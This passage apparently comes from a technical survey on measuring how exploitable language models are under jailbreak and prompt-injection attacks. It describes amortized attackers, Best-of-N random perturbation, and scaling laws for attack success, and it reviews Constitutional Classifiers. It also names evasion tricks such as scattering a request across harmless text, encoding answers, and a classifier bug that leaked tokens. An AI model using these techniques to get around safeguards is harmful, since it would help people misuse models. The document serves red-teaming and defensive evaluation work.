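| Llama 2 7B, warm start | 20.9% | 23.4% | 12.5% | 46.1% |

On Vicuna-7B, AdvPrompter's first attempt scores 36 points below AutoDAN's on the training requests and drops another 23 points on new ones. AutoDAN's result is a lower bound on $R$, so the true gap may be larger. For Llama 2, the warm start added 15 points on the training requests without changing AdvPrompter's capacity, so imperfect training caused at least that much of the gap.

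With ten tries, AdvPrompter recovers most of the lost success rate on Vicuna-7B, and each attack takes only a second or two. The success rates come from a judge that looks for refusal phrases. A stricter grader lowered the 87.5% success rate to 72.8%.

### When a trained attacker beats separate searches

The inequality $A\le R$ compares perfect optimizers, but a real search may stop far below $R$. Suppose a randomly written attack has a 1-in-10,000 chance of breaking a certain request. If all failures look the same to the judge, a search gets no guidance from them and has only an 18% chance of finding a success in 2,000 queries. An amortized attacker may already have learned from easier requests a disguise that also works on this one. Similarly, in Zou and colleagues' GCG experiments, a suffix optimized on 25 requests did better than a separate search for each.

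Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, found that GCG misses working attacks partly because it returns the suffix with the lowest loss. This loss can be low even when the first token of the target reply is still unlikely, in which case the defender tends to open with a refusal and continue safely. On 30 random requests against Llama 2 7B, the returned suffix worked for 20% of requests, but for 77%, at least one suffix tested during the search worked. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) finds that one long greedy search can also miss promising suffixes, and proposes running several short searches and then refining the best results.

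Liao and Sun collected the successful suffixes for 318 requests and trained a generator, AmpleGCG, on them. They then compared it with GCG on 100 other requests:

| Method | Suffixes tried per request | Requests broken | Time for 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate GCG searches | 1 | 1% | 122 hours |
| Separate GCG searches | 192,000 | 16% | 122 hours |
| One GCG search for shared suffixes | 1 | 39% | 6 hours |
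| One GCG search for shared suffixes | 257 | 94% | 6 hours |
| AmpleGCG | 200 | 99% | 6 minutes |

This reverses the order expected in theory, but the choice of requests exaggerates the difference. Liao and Sun picked 56 of the 100 requests because separate searches had already failed on them. On the 30 random requests, separate searches broke 77% and shared suffixes broke 83%, counting a request as broken if any saved suffix worked. Still, AmpleGCG broke at least 55 of the 56 hard requests with 200 suffixes per request, so working attacks existed for nearly all of them.

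Training an attacker on many requests helps only if it succeeds on some of them. Against the frontier defenders in *Climbing the Hill*, a trained attacker can get stuck just as a search on a single request can.

### When training pays for itself

If training uses $C$ queries, each later request uses $c$, and a separate search uses $s$, training is cheaper once the number of requests $n$ satisfies

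$$C+cn<sn,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n>\frac{C}{s-c}.$$

If training the attacker takes 20,000 queries, each request afterwards takes 10, and each separate search takes 2,000, the two methods need the same number of queries at $20{,}000/1{,}990\approx10.05$ requests. Ten requests take 20,100 queries with the trained attacker and 20,000 with separate searches. Eleven take 20,110 with the trained attacker and 22,000 with separate searches, so training needs fewer queries for eleven or more requests.

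The threshold is often much higher. AdvPrompter took 16 hours and 12 minutes to train against a 7-billion-parameter model, while each GCG or AutoDAN attack took roughly 20 minutes. On equal hardware, AdvPrompter would save time after about 50 requests. AmpleGCG learned from separate searches on 445 requests, which would have taken about 540 hours at the speed in the table, so it saves time only after about 445 new requests. Shah and colleagues used about 19,200 attempts to train each prompt-injection attacker, then eight for each test case. Compared with a search limited to 90 queries, like PAIR, their attacker would need fewer attempts overall only from the 235th case, more than twice the 108 cases they tested.

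More efficient searches raise the threshold further. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 89.8% on open models with ten queries per request. If a trained attacker also needs ten, it saves no queries per request and can never make up for the resources used to train it.

These calculations compare only resource use, not success rates, and they apply to one defender. After the AdvPrompter team trained Mistral-7B to refuse 2,000 of AdvPrompter's attacks, the attacker's first-try success rate on held-out requests fell from 58.7% to zero. Further training against the new defender made the attack work again, but only about a third as well as before. A tester who wants a fresh attacker for each version of a defender has to repeat the training each time.

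### Learning a range of attacks

Lochab, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *VERA* that general-purpose attackers often use generic exploits and miss weaknesses specific to one request. Their method trains a small attacker for a single request, and that attacker can then write any number of attacks for it. The training can therefore be reused for repeated attempts at the same request, but not for different requests.

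VERA uses variational inference, which approximates a complicated probability distribution with one that is easier to sample from. If $q(a)$ is the attacker's probability of writing attack $a$, and $P_0(a)$ is the probability under the original language model, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q}\big[\log p(x,a)+\log P_0(a)-\log q(a)\big].$$

The first term favours attacks that work, the second favours ordinary language, and the third favours varied attacks. The judge's score stands in for $p(x,a)$. At the optimum, $q(a)\propto p(x,a)P_0(a)$, so the attacker writes each attack in proportion to its success rate times its plausibility. If two equally plausible attacks succeed 90% and 30% of the time, the attacker uses them 75% and 25% of the time. Its average success rate is then 75%, below the 90% that a worst-case estimate needs.

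VERA succeeded on 70.0% of HarmBench requests against Vicuna-7B, compared with 65.5% for GCG. Against Llama 2 7B, it succeeded on 10.8%, compared with 32.5% for GCG. Against circuit breakers, it reached 9.6% and GCG 0%. Nasr and colleagues later reached 100% against that defense with reinforcement learning, so an attacker that produces varied prompts can still be weak. *VERA-V* (2025) extends the objective to prompts that combine text and images.

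Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are also trained to write attacks with probability proportional to their reward. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) uses one to collect successful attacks, then trains a fresh copy of the original language model to imitate them, because a GFlowNet alone was hard to tune. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, report that these networks are unstable and can collapse onto a few attacks despite their objective, especially when rewards are noisy. Part of the difficulty is estimating the total reward of all possible attacks, which is needed to convert rewards into probabilities. Kwon and colleagues avoid this estimate by comparing attacks in pairs, since the total cancels out of the ratio of two probabilities.

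A third approach needs no attack training. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) uses diffusion language models, which can fill in missing text at any position. The tester supplies a harmful reply, and the model fills in a prompt that could have led to it. The resulting prompts also work on models that the generator has never queried. But *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) points out that developers usually filter harmful text out of the training data, so the generator may be unreliable for the requests that matter most. The generator also doesn't adapt to the defender, so it is a useful baseline but a poor approximation to a best response.

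### Hybrid attackers

A tester can use a trained attacker to guide a separate search on each request. In one AdvPrompter experiment, the trained model proposed candidate tokens for AutoDAN, replacing AutoDAN's gradient-based choices. AutoDAN then typically needed about 48 candidates instead of 512 and ran about ten times faster, with similar or better success. *GASP* (2024) alternates between using feedback from the defender to search for suffixes and training its generator on the results. GPT-Red is also a trained attacker that searches during the test, using its query tool.

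Another option is to keep updating the attacker's weights during the attack on a single request, as *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does.

1. The attacker writes eight attacks on the request, and a graded reward scores the defender's replies.
2. The program adds the two best attacks saved from earlier rounds.
3. It updates a small LoRA adapter to make the highest-scoring attacks more likely.
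4. After 15 rounds, or 120 queries, it discards the adapter and starts the next request with the original attacker.

The update gives an attack with reward $r_i$ the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta r_j}}-\frac1m,$$

where $m$ is the number of attacks in the update and $\beta$ grows from round to round. Take the eight rewards from the earlier GRPO example: five zeros, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. With $\beta=5$, the best attack's advantage is about 4.5 times that of the second best, compared with 1.5 times under GRPO.

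Hu and colleagues compared the method with the same attacker making 120 attempts without updates. They used both an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B and *Jailbreak-R1* (2025), a version already trained to write jailbreaks. The figures are the share of HarmBench requests broken:

| Defender | Ordinary, fixed | Ordinary, updated | Jailbreak-R1, fixed | Jailbreak-R1, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 49.0% | 66.0% | 64.5% | 77.0% |
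| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.5% | 47.5% | 47.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.0% | 71.5% | 75.5% | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.0% | 44.0% | 58.5% | 76.5% |

Training an attacker beforehand raises the success rate considerably, as does updating it on each request, and doing both works best against every defender. Updating raised the average success rate from 55.9% to 72.4% when the average included a third type of attacker, which rewrites requests with a fixed set of techniques. Against Llama 3 8B, the ordinary attacker without updating needed about 17 times as many attempts to match the updated one.

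The same classifier supplies the reward and counts the final successes, but an independent judge ranked the methods in the same order. The method is sensitive to its settings, however. On Llama 3 8B, replacing the advantage formula with GRPO's lowered the success rate from 66% to 50%, and leaving out the saved attacks lowered it to 46%, slightly below the fixed attacker's 49%. A tester who got one of these choices wrong might conclude that updating the attacker doesn't help.

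### Which adversary each design resembles

| Design | What the success rate estimates | Closest real adversary |
|---|---|---|
| One attack text for every request | $U$, from below | Someone who copies a jailbreak from the internet |
| Amortized attacker, one try on new requests | How well one tool works without adaptation | Someone with a ready-made tool and many goals |
| Separate search for each request | $R$, from below | Someone with one goal and time to pursue it |
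| Hybrid | $R$, from below, usually more tightly | Someone with a strong tool who adapts it to one goal |

The first design raises the question of universal jailbreaks. Developers sometimes treat resistance to these as a separate safety standard. For exploitability as defined here, the target is $R$.

Testing only on unseen requests can understate what an attacker can do. *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference* (2022) considers training the network on the test data to remove its losses on unseen examples, but notes that this is impractical in most applications. It is practical for someone attacking a language model, who knows what they want to ask and can train on exactly that request. Shah and colleagues call an attacker that has seen the test case during training the stronger threat model. A low success rate on unseen requests shows that the trained attacker generalizes poorly, but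 that offers little protection against someone willing to train it on their own request.

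## How the estimate changes with attacker compute and skill

An attacker's success rate depends on how much compute it can use. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), a very simple attack on GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, succeeded on 50% of harmful requests with up to 100 attempts per request and on 89% with 10,000. Both figures are lower bounds on exploitability, but for different numbers of attempts, so a tester learns more from a curve of success rate against attempts than from either figure alone.

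An attacker can spend at least five things:

- queries to the defender, each of which shows how the defender responds to one attack
- tokens that the attacker model uses to plan or to draft attacks before sending one
- training steps, which improve the attacks on every later request
- the capability of the attacker model
- hours of expert work

Queries, private drafts, training compute and model capability can't be converted into one another at a fixed rate. Queries can get an account banned, unlike private drafts. Training takes the same compute whether the attacker has one request or a thousand. A weak model may never write an attack that a stronger one writes at once, however many tokens it uses. The rates also vary with the defender. Against Llama 3 8B, Hu and colleagues' attacker needed about 17 times as many attempts when it couldn't update its weights, and the factor could be quite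 different against another model. Converting everything into dollars helps with planning, but prices change and leave out the risk of a ban. A plot of the estimate against one of these resources should therefore hold the others fixed and include their values.

Measured exploitability can fall as the attacker's budget grows, for example if the attacker gets worse late in training, even though true exploitability can't. The tester should then keep the best earlier version of the attacker.

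### Repeated attempts

If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p=1\%$ and $k=100$, this is $1-0.99^{100}\approx63\%$.

A benchmark averages over requests with different values of $p$, which changes the shape of the curve. If half the requests have $p=2\%$ and the other half never succeed, the average success rate is still 1% for a single attempt, but 43% after 100. For a given single-attempt average, differences between requests always lower the success rate at larger $k$, because extra attempts add nothing on requests that are already broken and help little with the hardest ones.

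Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out what this does to the average. On any single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially. With $p=1\%$, it halves with every 69 extra attempts. But the average over a benchmark often follows a power law, which is much slower. The reason is the requests with very small $p$. If the density of requests near $p=0$ is $Cp^{\,b-1}$, the share still unbroken after $k$ attempts is about

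$$\int_0^\infty e^{-kp}\,C\,p^{\,b-1}\,dp=C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, a constant for any given $b$. With $b=0.5$, an attacker needs four times as many attempts to halve the unbroken share, no matter how many it has already made. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions, so an exact power law in the average implies this pattern of hard requests.

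All of this assumes that the attempts differ. Sending the same prompt 100 times to a defender that always gives the same answer counts as only one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking this by dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts. The result should be close to 1.

A tester who has stored $n$ attempts on a request, $c$ of them successful, can calculate the success rate for any smaller budget $k$ without fitting a curve:

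$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With $c = 4$ successes in $n = 100$ attempts, a random set of ten contains at least one success 35% of the time. In a random order, the first success comes on average at attempt $(n+1)/(c+1)$, which is about 20. The formula for the chance of success within a budget can't be used for budgets larger than $n$, which a determined attacker would have.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

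Hughes and colleagues used an attack that repeatedly makes small random changes to a request, such as scrambling letters or changing capitalization, until an answer is judged harmful. The attack doesn't use failed attempts to guide later ones. They ran it on 159 HarmBench requests, with GPT-4o as the judge and a manual check of every apparent success.

Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single unaltered request succeeded 0.6% of the time. An attack that randomly changed the request on each attempt succeeded 41% of the time with 100 attempts and 78% with 10,000. Resending the unaltered request 500 times worked far less often, so the random changes mattered. The successful prompts were mostly unreliable and produced harmful answers only about 20% of the time when resent.

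Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve

$$-\log(\text{ASR})=aN^{-b},$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts and ASR is the share of requests broken. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, they predicted the success rate of the text attack at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for the models that turned out to be easiest to break.

A better attack can succeed with far fewer attempts. Combining the random changes with many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, cut the attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6,000 to 274. GPT-Red instead benefits from extra queries by learning from each reply.

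### Does the power law hold?

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tried to predict success at 1,000 attempts from 100. The obvious method estimates $p$, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from each request's 100 attempts and then computes $1-(1-p)^{1000}$. This treats a request with no successes as unbreakable. Across 12 combinations of attack, target and judge, the method's average error was 12.0 percentage points, and nearly all the errors were underestimates.

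Feng and colleagues instead fit one distribution, called a beta distribution, to the values of $p$ across all requests, which allows for values too small to show up in 100 attempts. The prediction is then

$$1-(1-\text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac nN\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $\text{ASR}_n$ is the success rate at the small budget $n$, and $\alpha$ comes from the fit. This lowered the average error to 1.7 points.

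*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) still uses a power law in the number of attempts to describe the share of requests that remain unbroken, but argues that the exponent is not fixed. Biroli attacked open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on up to 400 requests, mostly by adding random noise to the numerical form of the input. On two Qwen models, he made 10,000 attempts per request. The exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at a few hundred. Doubling the attempts lowers the unbroken share by only 7% when the exponent is 0.1, but by 75% when it is 2. A power law fitted to the early part of such a curve will therefore underestimate how many requests later attempts will break.

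Biroli's alternative assumes that $\log p$ is roughly normally distributed across requests. He fitted both models to 100 attempts and used them to predict the share of requests still unbroken after 10,000. His model was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, and the beta model by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9. The judge is a weakness of the main experiments, because a human check of one model's answers found that only 14% of the recorded jailbreaks were harmful. With a stricter judge, 79% of the recorded jailbreaks were harmful. The fitted values changed, but Biroli's model still predicted better than the beta model.

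*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) reports a different departure from the power law. Without an optimized attack, some requests have success probabilities very close to zero, so the average success rate rises slowly with more attempts. A strong attack can raise the probability on every request. In one GCG experiment on Llama 3.2 3B, even the most resistant requests had about a 10% chance of success per attempt. At that rate, the chance that every attempt on a request fails drops to 1% after 44 attempts, and the share of requests still unbroken falls exponentially. A stronger commercial model still followed a power law under attack.

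Biroli suspects that such exponential curves come from using too few requests. Any finite benchmark has a hardest request, and once the attack has succeeded on all the others, the curve depends only on that one. In his data, the switch to exponential decline came later when he included more requests. This is good evidence about his own attack, but he says his model doesn't cover GCG, which optimizes its prompt instead of varying it at random. Both explanations can be right, and testing an optimized attack on benchmarks of increasing size would help distinguish them.

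### A more capable attacker, or a defender that reasons longer

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models, using attacks in which a language model imitates a human red-teamer. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The researchers derived a curve that predicts success against a given target from the capability gap between the two models. An attacker's success rate also correlated with its scores on the social science questions of a general knowledge benchmark, so persuasion may matter more than technical knowledge.

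If this trend holds, a tester who keeps using the same attacker model will see success rates fall as new defenders become more capable, even if their safeguards haven't improved. Results with human attackers support this interpretation. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attacks from a public competition and found that differences in capability account for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

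An attacker's success also depends on its training, not only on its general capability. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker with reinforcement learning, which raised its success rate against GPT-4.1 from 60% to 91%. A capability curve for untrained attackers can therefore greatly underestimate the success rate of a small trained one.

The defender can also spend more compute. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer before answering. The success rate of a variety of attacks fell, in many cases to nearly zero, even though the models had no special training against them. But there were important exceptions, and the researchers also found attacks aimed at the reasoning itself.

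*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found similar gains in robustness in smaller open models, as long as the attacker couldn't see the reasoning. When the attacker could see it, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust, likely in part because it has more places where harmful content can appear. Hiding the reasoning may not be enough, because some attacks extract it and others act through the tools a model uses while it reasons.

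*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) argues that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already robust. It proposes that a model can only follow its safety instructions during an attack if the attacked input is close enough to what it saw in training. If so, longer reasoning does little for a weak defender. Similarly, more search reduced the cyclic attacker's win rate against KataGo but didn't remove the weakness. Results for a reasoning model should therefore include both the attacker's budget and how much the defender could reason.

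### Success after k attempts in system cards

Developers have begun to publish parts of this curve in system cards, the documents they release with new models. The most detailed figures concern prompt injection. The first row of the table below comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the next from VentureBeat's account of the Opus 4.6 card, and the last from Schneier. The right-hand column shows what the formula predicts if every attempt has the same independent chance of success.

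| Model | One attempt | More attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | 38%, 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |

In every case the real curve rises more slowly than the formula predicts. Some scenarios are probably much harder than others, and attempts on the same scenario may be similar. A model's single-attempt rate alone is therefore not enough to predict its risk after 100 attempts. For Opus 4.5, that prediction would be off by 36 percentage points, even with the same model and the same attacks.

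The measured benefit of safeguards also depends on the attacker's budget. VentureBeat reports that safeguards lowered the single-attempt success rate against Claude Opus 4.8 on coding tasks from 7.03% to 2.09%. If attempts were independent, an attacker could offset this with about 3.4 times as many attempts. With the graphical interface, safeguards on Opus 4.6 reduced the success rate after 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%. On coding tasks, the same model resisted all 200 attempts even without safeguards, so a single rate for a model can also hide large differences between its uses.

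Claude Opus 5 did much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The headline goes well beyond these results, which cover particular attackers and, in Gray Swan's test, only 15 attempts.

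### Expert time

AISI measures how long an expert red-teamer takes to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of malicious requests. In tests on biological misuse, the time rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two leading systems released six months apart. The expert broke the first system with a publicly known weakness but had to develop a new attack for the second.

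This is progress on one kind of request, though the evidence comes from only two systems. AISI found much less improvement in other areas, and the same model could take far longer to break on biological misuse than on other requests. Open-weight models remained quick to break because an attacker can cheaply remove their refusals and switch off any filters.

Later figures are hard to add to this series. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that AISI's red team had obtained hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. That test concerned a different kind of request, and six hours for a team may be more work than seven hours for one person. The team also used an algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to another system. An hour of expert time now often includes a lot of computation, which makes it harder to compare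 with an hour of manual work in 2024.

### When two curves cross

Suppose an even defender fails 1% of the time on every request. An uneven defender fails half the time on one request in ten but only 0.01% of the time on the rest. These are the shares of requests broken after different numbers of independent attempts:

| Attempts per request | Even defender | Uneven defender |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
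| 10 | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 10.9% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 18.6% |

The uneven defender looks five times worse in a single-attempt test and almost six times better after 100 attempts. Both rankings are correct, but the top rows matter more to a service that locks users out after a few suspicious messages, and the bottom rows matter more to someone worried about automated attacks.

Biroli's formula and fitted values imply a similar crossing between real models. They give a success rate of roughly 20% for Llama 3.1 8B and 6% for Gemma 2 9B after one attempt, but about 86% and 96% after 100. The spread between requests in real models is therefore wide enough to reverse which model looks more exploitable, although these figures aren't a fair ranking because he adjusted the strength of the noise separately for each model. Biroli suggests that defenders might benefit from a wide spread,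 since a few extremely resistant requests can keep failing even when the attacker has a very large budget, but that benefit wouldn't be worth it if the easy requests were the most dangerous ones.

The ranking of attackers can also change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, Feng and colleagues found that random text changes did worse than ADV-LLM, a trained suffix generator, on a single attempt but overtook it by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, random changes had succeeded on 92.6% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75.2%. A tester who chose the attacker with the higher single-attempt success rate would therefore have chosen the weaker one for a large budget.

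Two points are sometimes enough to rule out a crossing between two models' failure curves. In the Gray Swan test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3.1% of the time after one attempt, and Claude Opus 5 failed 2.0% of the time after 15. The failure rate can't fall as attempts increase, so Opus 5 must have the lower rate at every budget from 1 to 15 attempts, apart from sampling error. These results don't show which model would have the lower rate after 100 attempts.

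### Cost to break

Another way to summarize a curve is to choose a success rate $\tau$ and report the smallest budget that reaches it:

$$B_\tau=\min\{B:\ S(B)\ge\tau\},$$

where $S(B)$ is the success rate at budget $B$. Tseng and colleagues' measures of robustness in Go follow the same idea. A cost is easier to compare with what an attacker might gain. For example, the 100-attempt attack that broke GPT-4o on half of the requests cost $9 to run.

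Feng and colleagues use 200 attempts on each request to estimate how many attempts are needed to break 95% of requests. In three tests, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These are good predictions, but none required extrapolating very far.

The choice of $\tau$ matters as much as the choice of budget did. In the example above, reaching 10% takes 11 attempts against the even defender and 8 against the uneven one. Reaching 50% takes 69 and nearly 5,900 attempts, respectively. Reporting the number of attempts needed for several success rates shows this difference, but it amounts to publishing the curve again.

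Testers can also overestimate the effort needed to break a model. If an expert breaks it in seven hours, the easiest attack takes at most seven hours of similar work, but a better method might take ten minutes. If nobody succeeds, the testers learn only that their own methods require more effort than they put in.

The main objection to measuring safety by the effort an attack takes is that the measurement describes today's attackers. AISI's 10-minute result was so low because somebody had already published the weakness, which made the model easier to break even though the model itself hadn't changed. New tools can have the same effect. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Estimates based on manual work may no longer apply to attackers who have such a tool.

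An estimate of how hard a model is to break today is still useful to a developer who runs it as a service, since the developer can retest the model when new attacks appear and change the safeguards. AISI argues that strong defences can delay misuse long enough for society to prepare, even if they eventually fail. But nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so its developer has to consider how hard it will be to break for as long as people keep copies.

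## Average success rate or a universal jailbreak

AISI measured how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works across a range of requests. Most success rates are averages over requests, often with a different attack for each one. A defender can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### Three summaries of the same results

Suppose a tester knows $p(x,a)$ for every request $x$ in a set and every attack $a$. Three numbers could summarize the results:

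$$R=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_a p(x,a)\big],\qquad W=\max_x\max_a p(x,a),\qquad M=\max_a\min_x p(x,a).$$

$R$ is the same average as before, with the best attack chosen for each request. $W$ is the success rate on the request where the defender is weakest. $M$ is the highest success rate that one attack can guarantee on every request, so a universal jailbreak exists if $M$ is high.

For $R$, the attacker picks an attack after seeing the request, while for $M$ it must first pick a single attack that has to work on whatever request comes up. Even if every request has some attack that works on it, there may be no single attack that works on all of them.

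In an example with three requests, attacks A, B and C each succeed 90% of the time on a different request and never on the other two. Attack D succeeds 50% of the time on each request.

| Summary | Only A, B and C | With D added |
|---|---|---|
| Average over requests, best attack on each ($R$) | 90% | 90% |
| Weakest request ($W$) | 90% | 90% |
| Average for the best single attack | 30% | 50% |
| Best single attack on its hardest request ($M$) | 0% | 50% |

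Adding D gives the attacker a reusable attack but changes neither $R$ nor $W$, because A, B and C are still better on their own requests.

For these three requests, D is the worse choice. With one try at each, an attacker with A, B and C gets all three answers 73% of the time, and an attacker with only D gets them 12.5% of the time. D becomes valuable on the fourth request because, if it works there too, the attacker doesn't have to search again, as someone with only A, B and C would. A test of universality should therefore include requests that weren't used in the search, as Zou and colleagues' test of GCG did in 2023.

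This advantage shrinks if searching takes little effort. At PAIR's limit of 90 queries per request, separate searches on 50 requests take at most 4,500 queries, which a program can easily send. The absence of a universal jailbreak mainly protects against attackers for whom each new search takes a lot of effort.

### Harm that needs many answers, and harm that needs one

Someone without scientific training who wants to make a chemical weapon needs good answers to a long series of questions. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a model significantly helps such a person only if it answers the vast majority of the questions reliably and in specific detail. A universal jailbreak gets the model to do this, so they designed their defense to stop universal jailbreaks.

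They illustrate the argument with a model of a project in which every one of $N$ steps must succeed. A step succeeds 95% of the time if the attacker gets full detail from the language model, and 50% of the time with half the detail. Their best red-teamer got full detail on six questions out of ten, so they assume a 60% chance of full detail and a 40% chance of half. The chance of completing a step is then

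$$0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.5=0.77.$$

Safeguards reduce the overall chance of success in a 50-step project from $0.95^{50}\approx7.7\%$ to $0.77^{50}\approx0.0002\%$, a factor of about 36,000. Sharma and colleagues, who sampled from the model, give a median factor of 100,000.

They present this only as an illustration, and it depends heavily on assuming that one failed step ends the project. If the attacker notices each failure and can try again with the same chance of success, 50 steps take about 65 tries with the safeguards and 53 without, so the safeguards hardly matter. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts could recover from some errors by asking more questions. But non-experts often can't tell which answer was wrong, and the argument for focusing on universal jailbreaks is strongest in those cases.

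An attacker may need only one success against an AI agent to do serious harm. AISI reports that people increasingly entrust agents with high-stakes activities such as transferring assets. Suppose an agent always refuses 99 of 100 harmful actions, but an attacker can get it to do the other one, emptying a bank account, 90% of the time. The average success rate is 0.9% and no universal attack exists. But a thief needs only that one action, so the relevant number is $W$, which is 90%.

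$W$ doesn't measure how much damage each request would do. A high $W$ isn't a serious concern if the weakest request is for a rude poem, so a tester should either limit the set to serious harms or weight each request by its damage. $W$ is also easy to overestimate. If the true success rate is 5% on each of 100 requests and the tester makes 20 attempts at each, there is about an 80% chance that at least one request shows a success rate of 20% or more. Re-estimating the rate from new attempts at the apparently weakest request would correct this.

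### Constitutional Classifiers

In 2023, universal jailbreaks were easy to find. Besides GCG's suffixes, people shared role-play templates such as "Do Anything Now", into which a user could paste almost any request. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters designed to stop universal jailbreaks. One classifier checks the user's input, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop the model at any token. Anthropic trained both on examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

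Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype that guarded the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

1. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part, and gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
2. A language model without safeguards answered each question, and its answers supplied a checklist of key information.
3. An attack counted as successful on a question if the answer scored at least half as much on the checklist as the unguarded model's average answer.
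4. One report could earn up to \$15,000, depending on how many questions its jailbreak answered. The program paid out \$95,000 in total.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), but they warn that this figure relies on self-reported hours and may be too high. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which was too much to deploy it in that form.

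One jailbreak that at first seemed universal depended on a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count it as a failure of the classifiers, but it would count as a failure of the defender as defined here, because a real attacker could use the same error.

The researchers then built a version of the classifiers for chemical weapons that took less compute to run and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. On a synthetic set of 10,000 jailbreak prompts, it reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. No single way of transforming the requests got the model to answer all ten test questions. However, the set of prompts was fixed, and nobody adapted it to the classifiers.

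In a public demo in February 2025, which also concerned chemical weapons, people could adapt their attacks. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get the model to answer eight questions. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline. Participants had some advantages over real attackers, since an automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Still, the 4.4% success rate on the static set did not rule out a universal jailbreak for classifiers of this kind.

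The demo also shows a limit of universality as a standard. Two of the four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions without a jailbreak that met Anthropic's criteria for being universal. They did more work than the winner but got the same kind of information.

### The 2026 successor

Attackers had found two ways around the original classifiers. They could scatter a harmful request across harmless-looking text, or have the model write its answer in a code that made no sense without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded with an "exchange" classifier, which reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it. To save computation, the final version first runs a very lightweight check on the model's internal activations and sends only suspicious conversations, about 5.5% of traffic, to the larger classifier.

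They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. A universal attack had to get answers to all eight at that level of detail.

| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal attacks in the bounty program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
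| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a large one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Activation check, then a large classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

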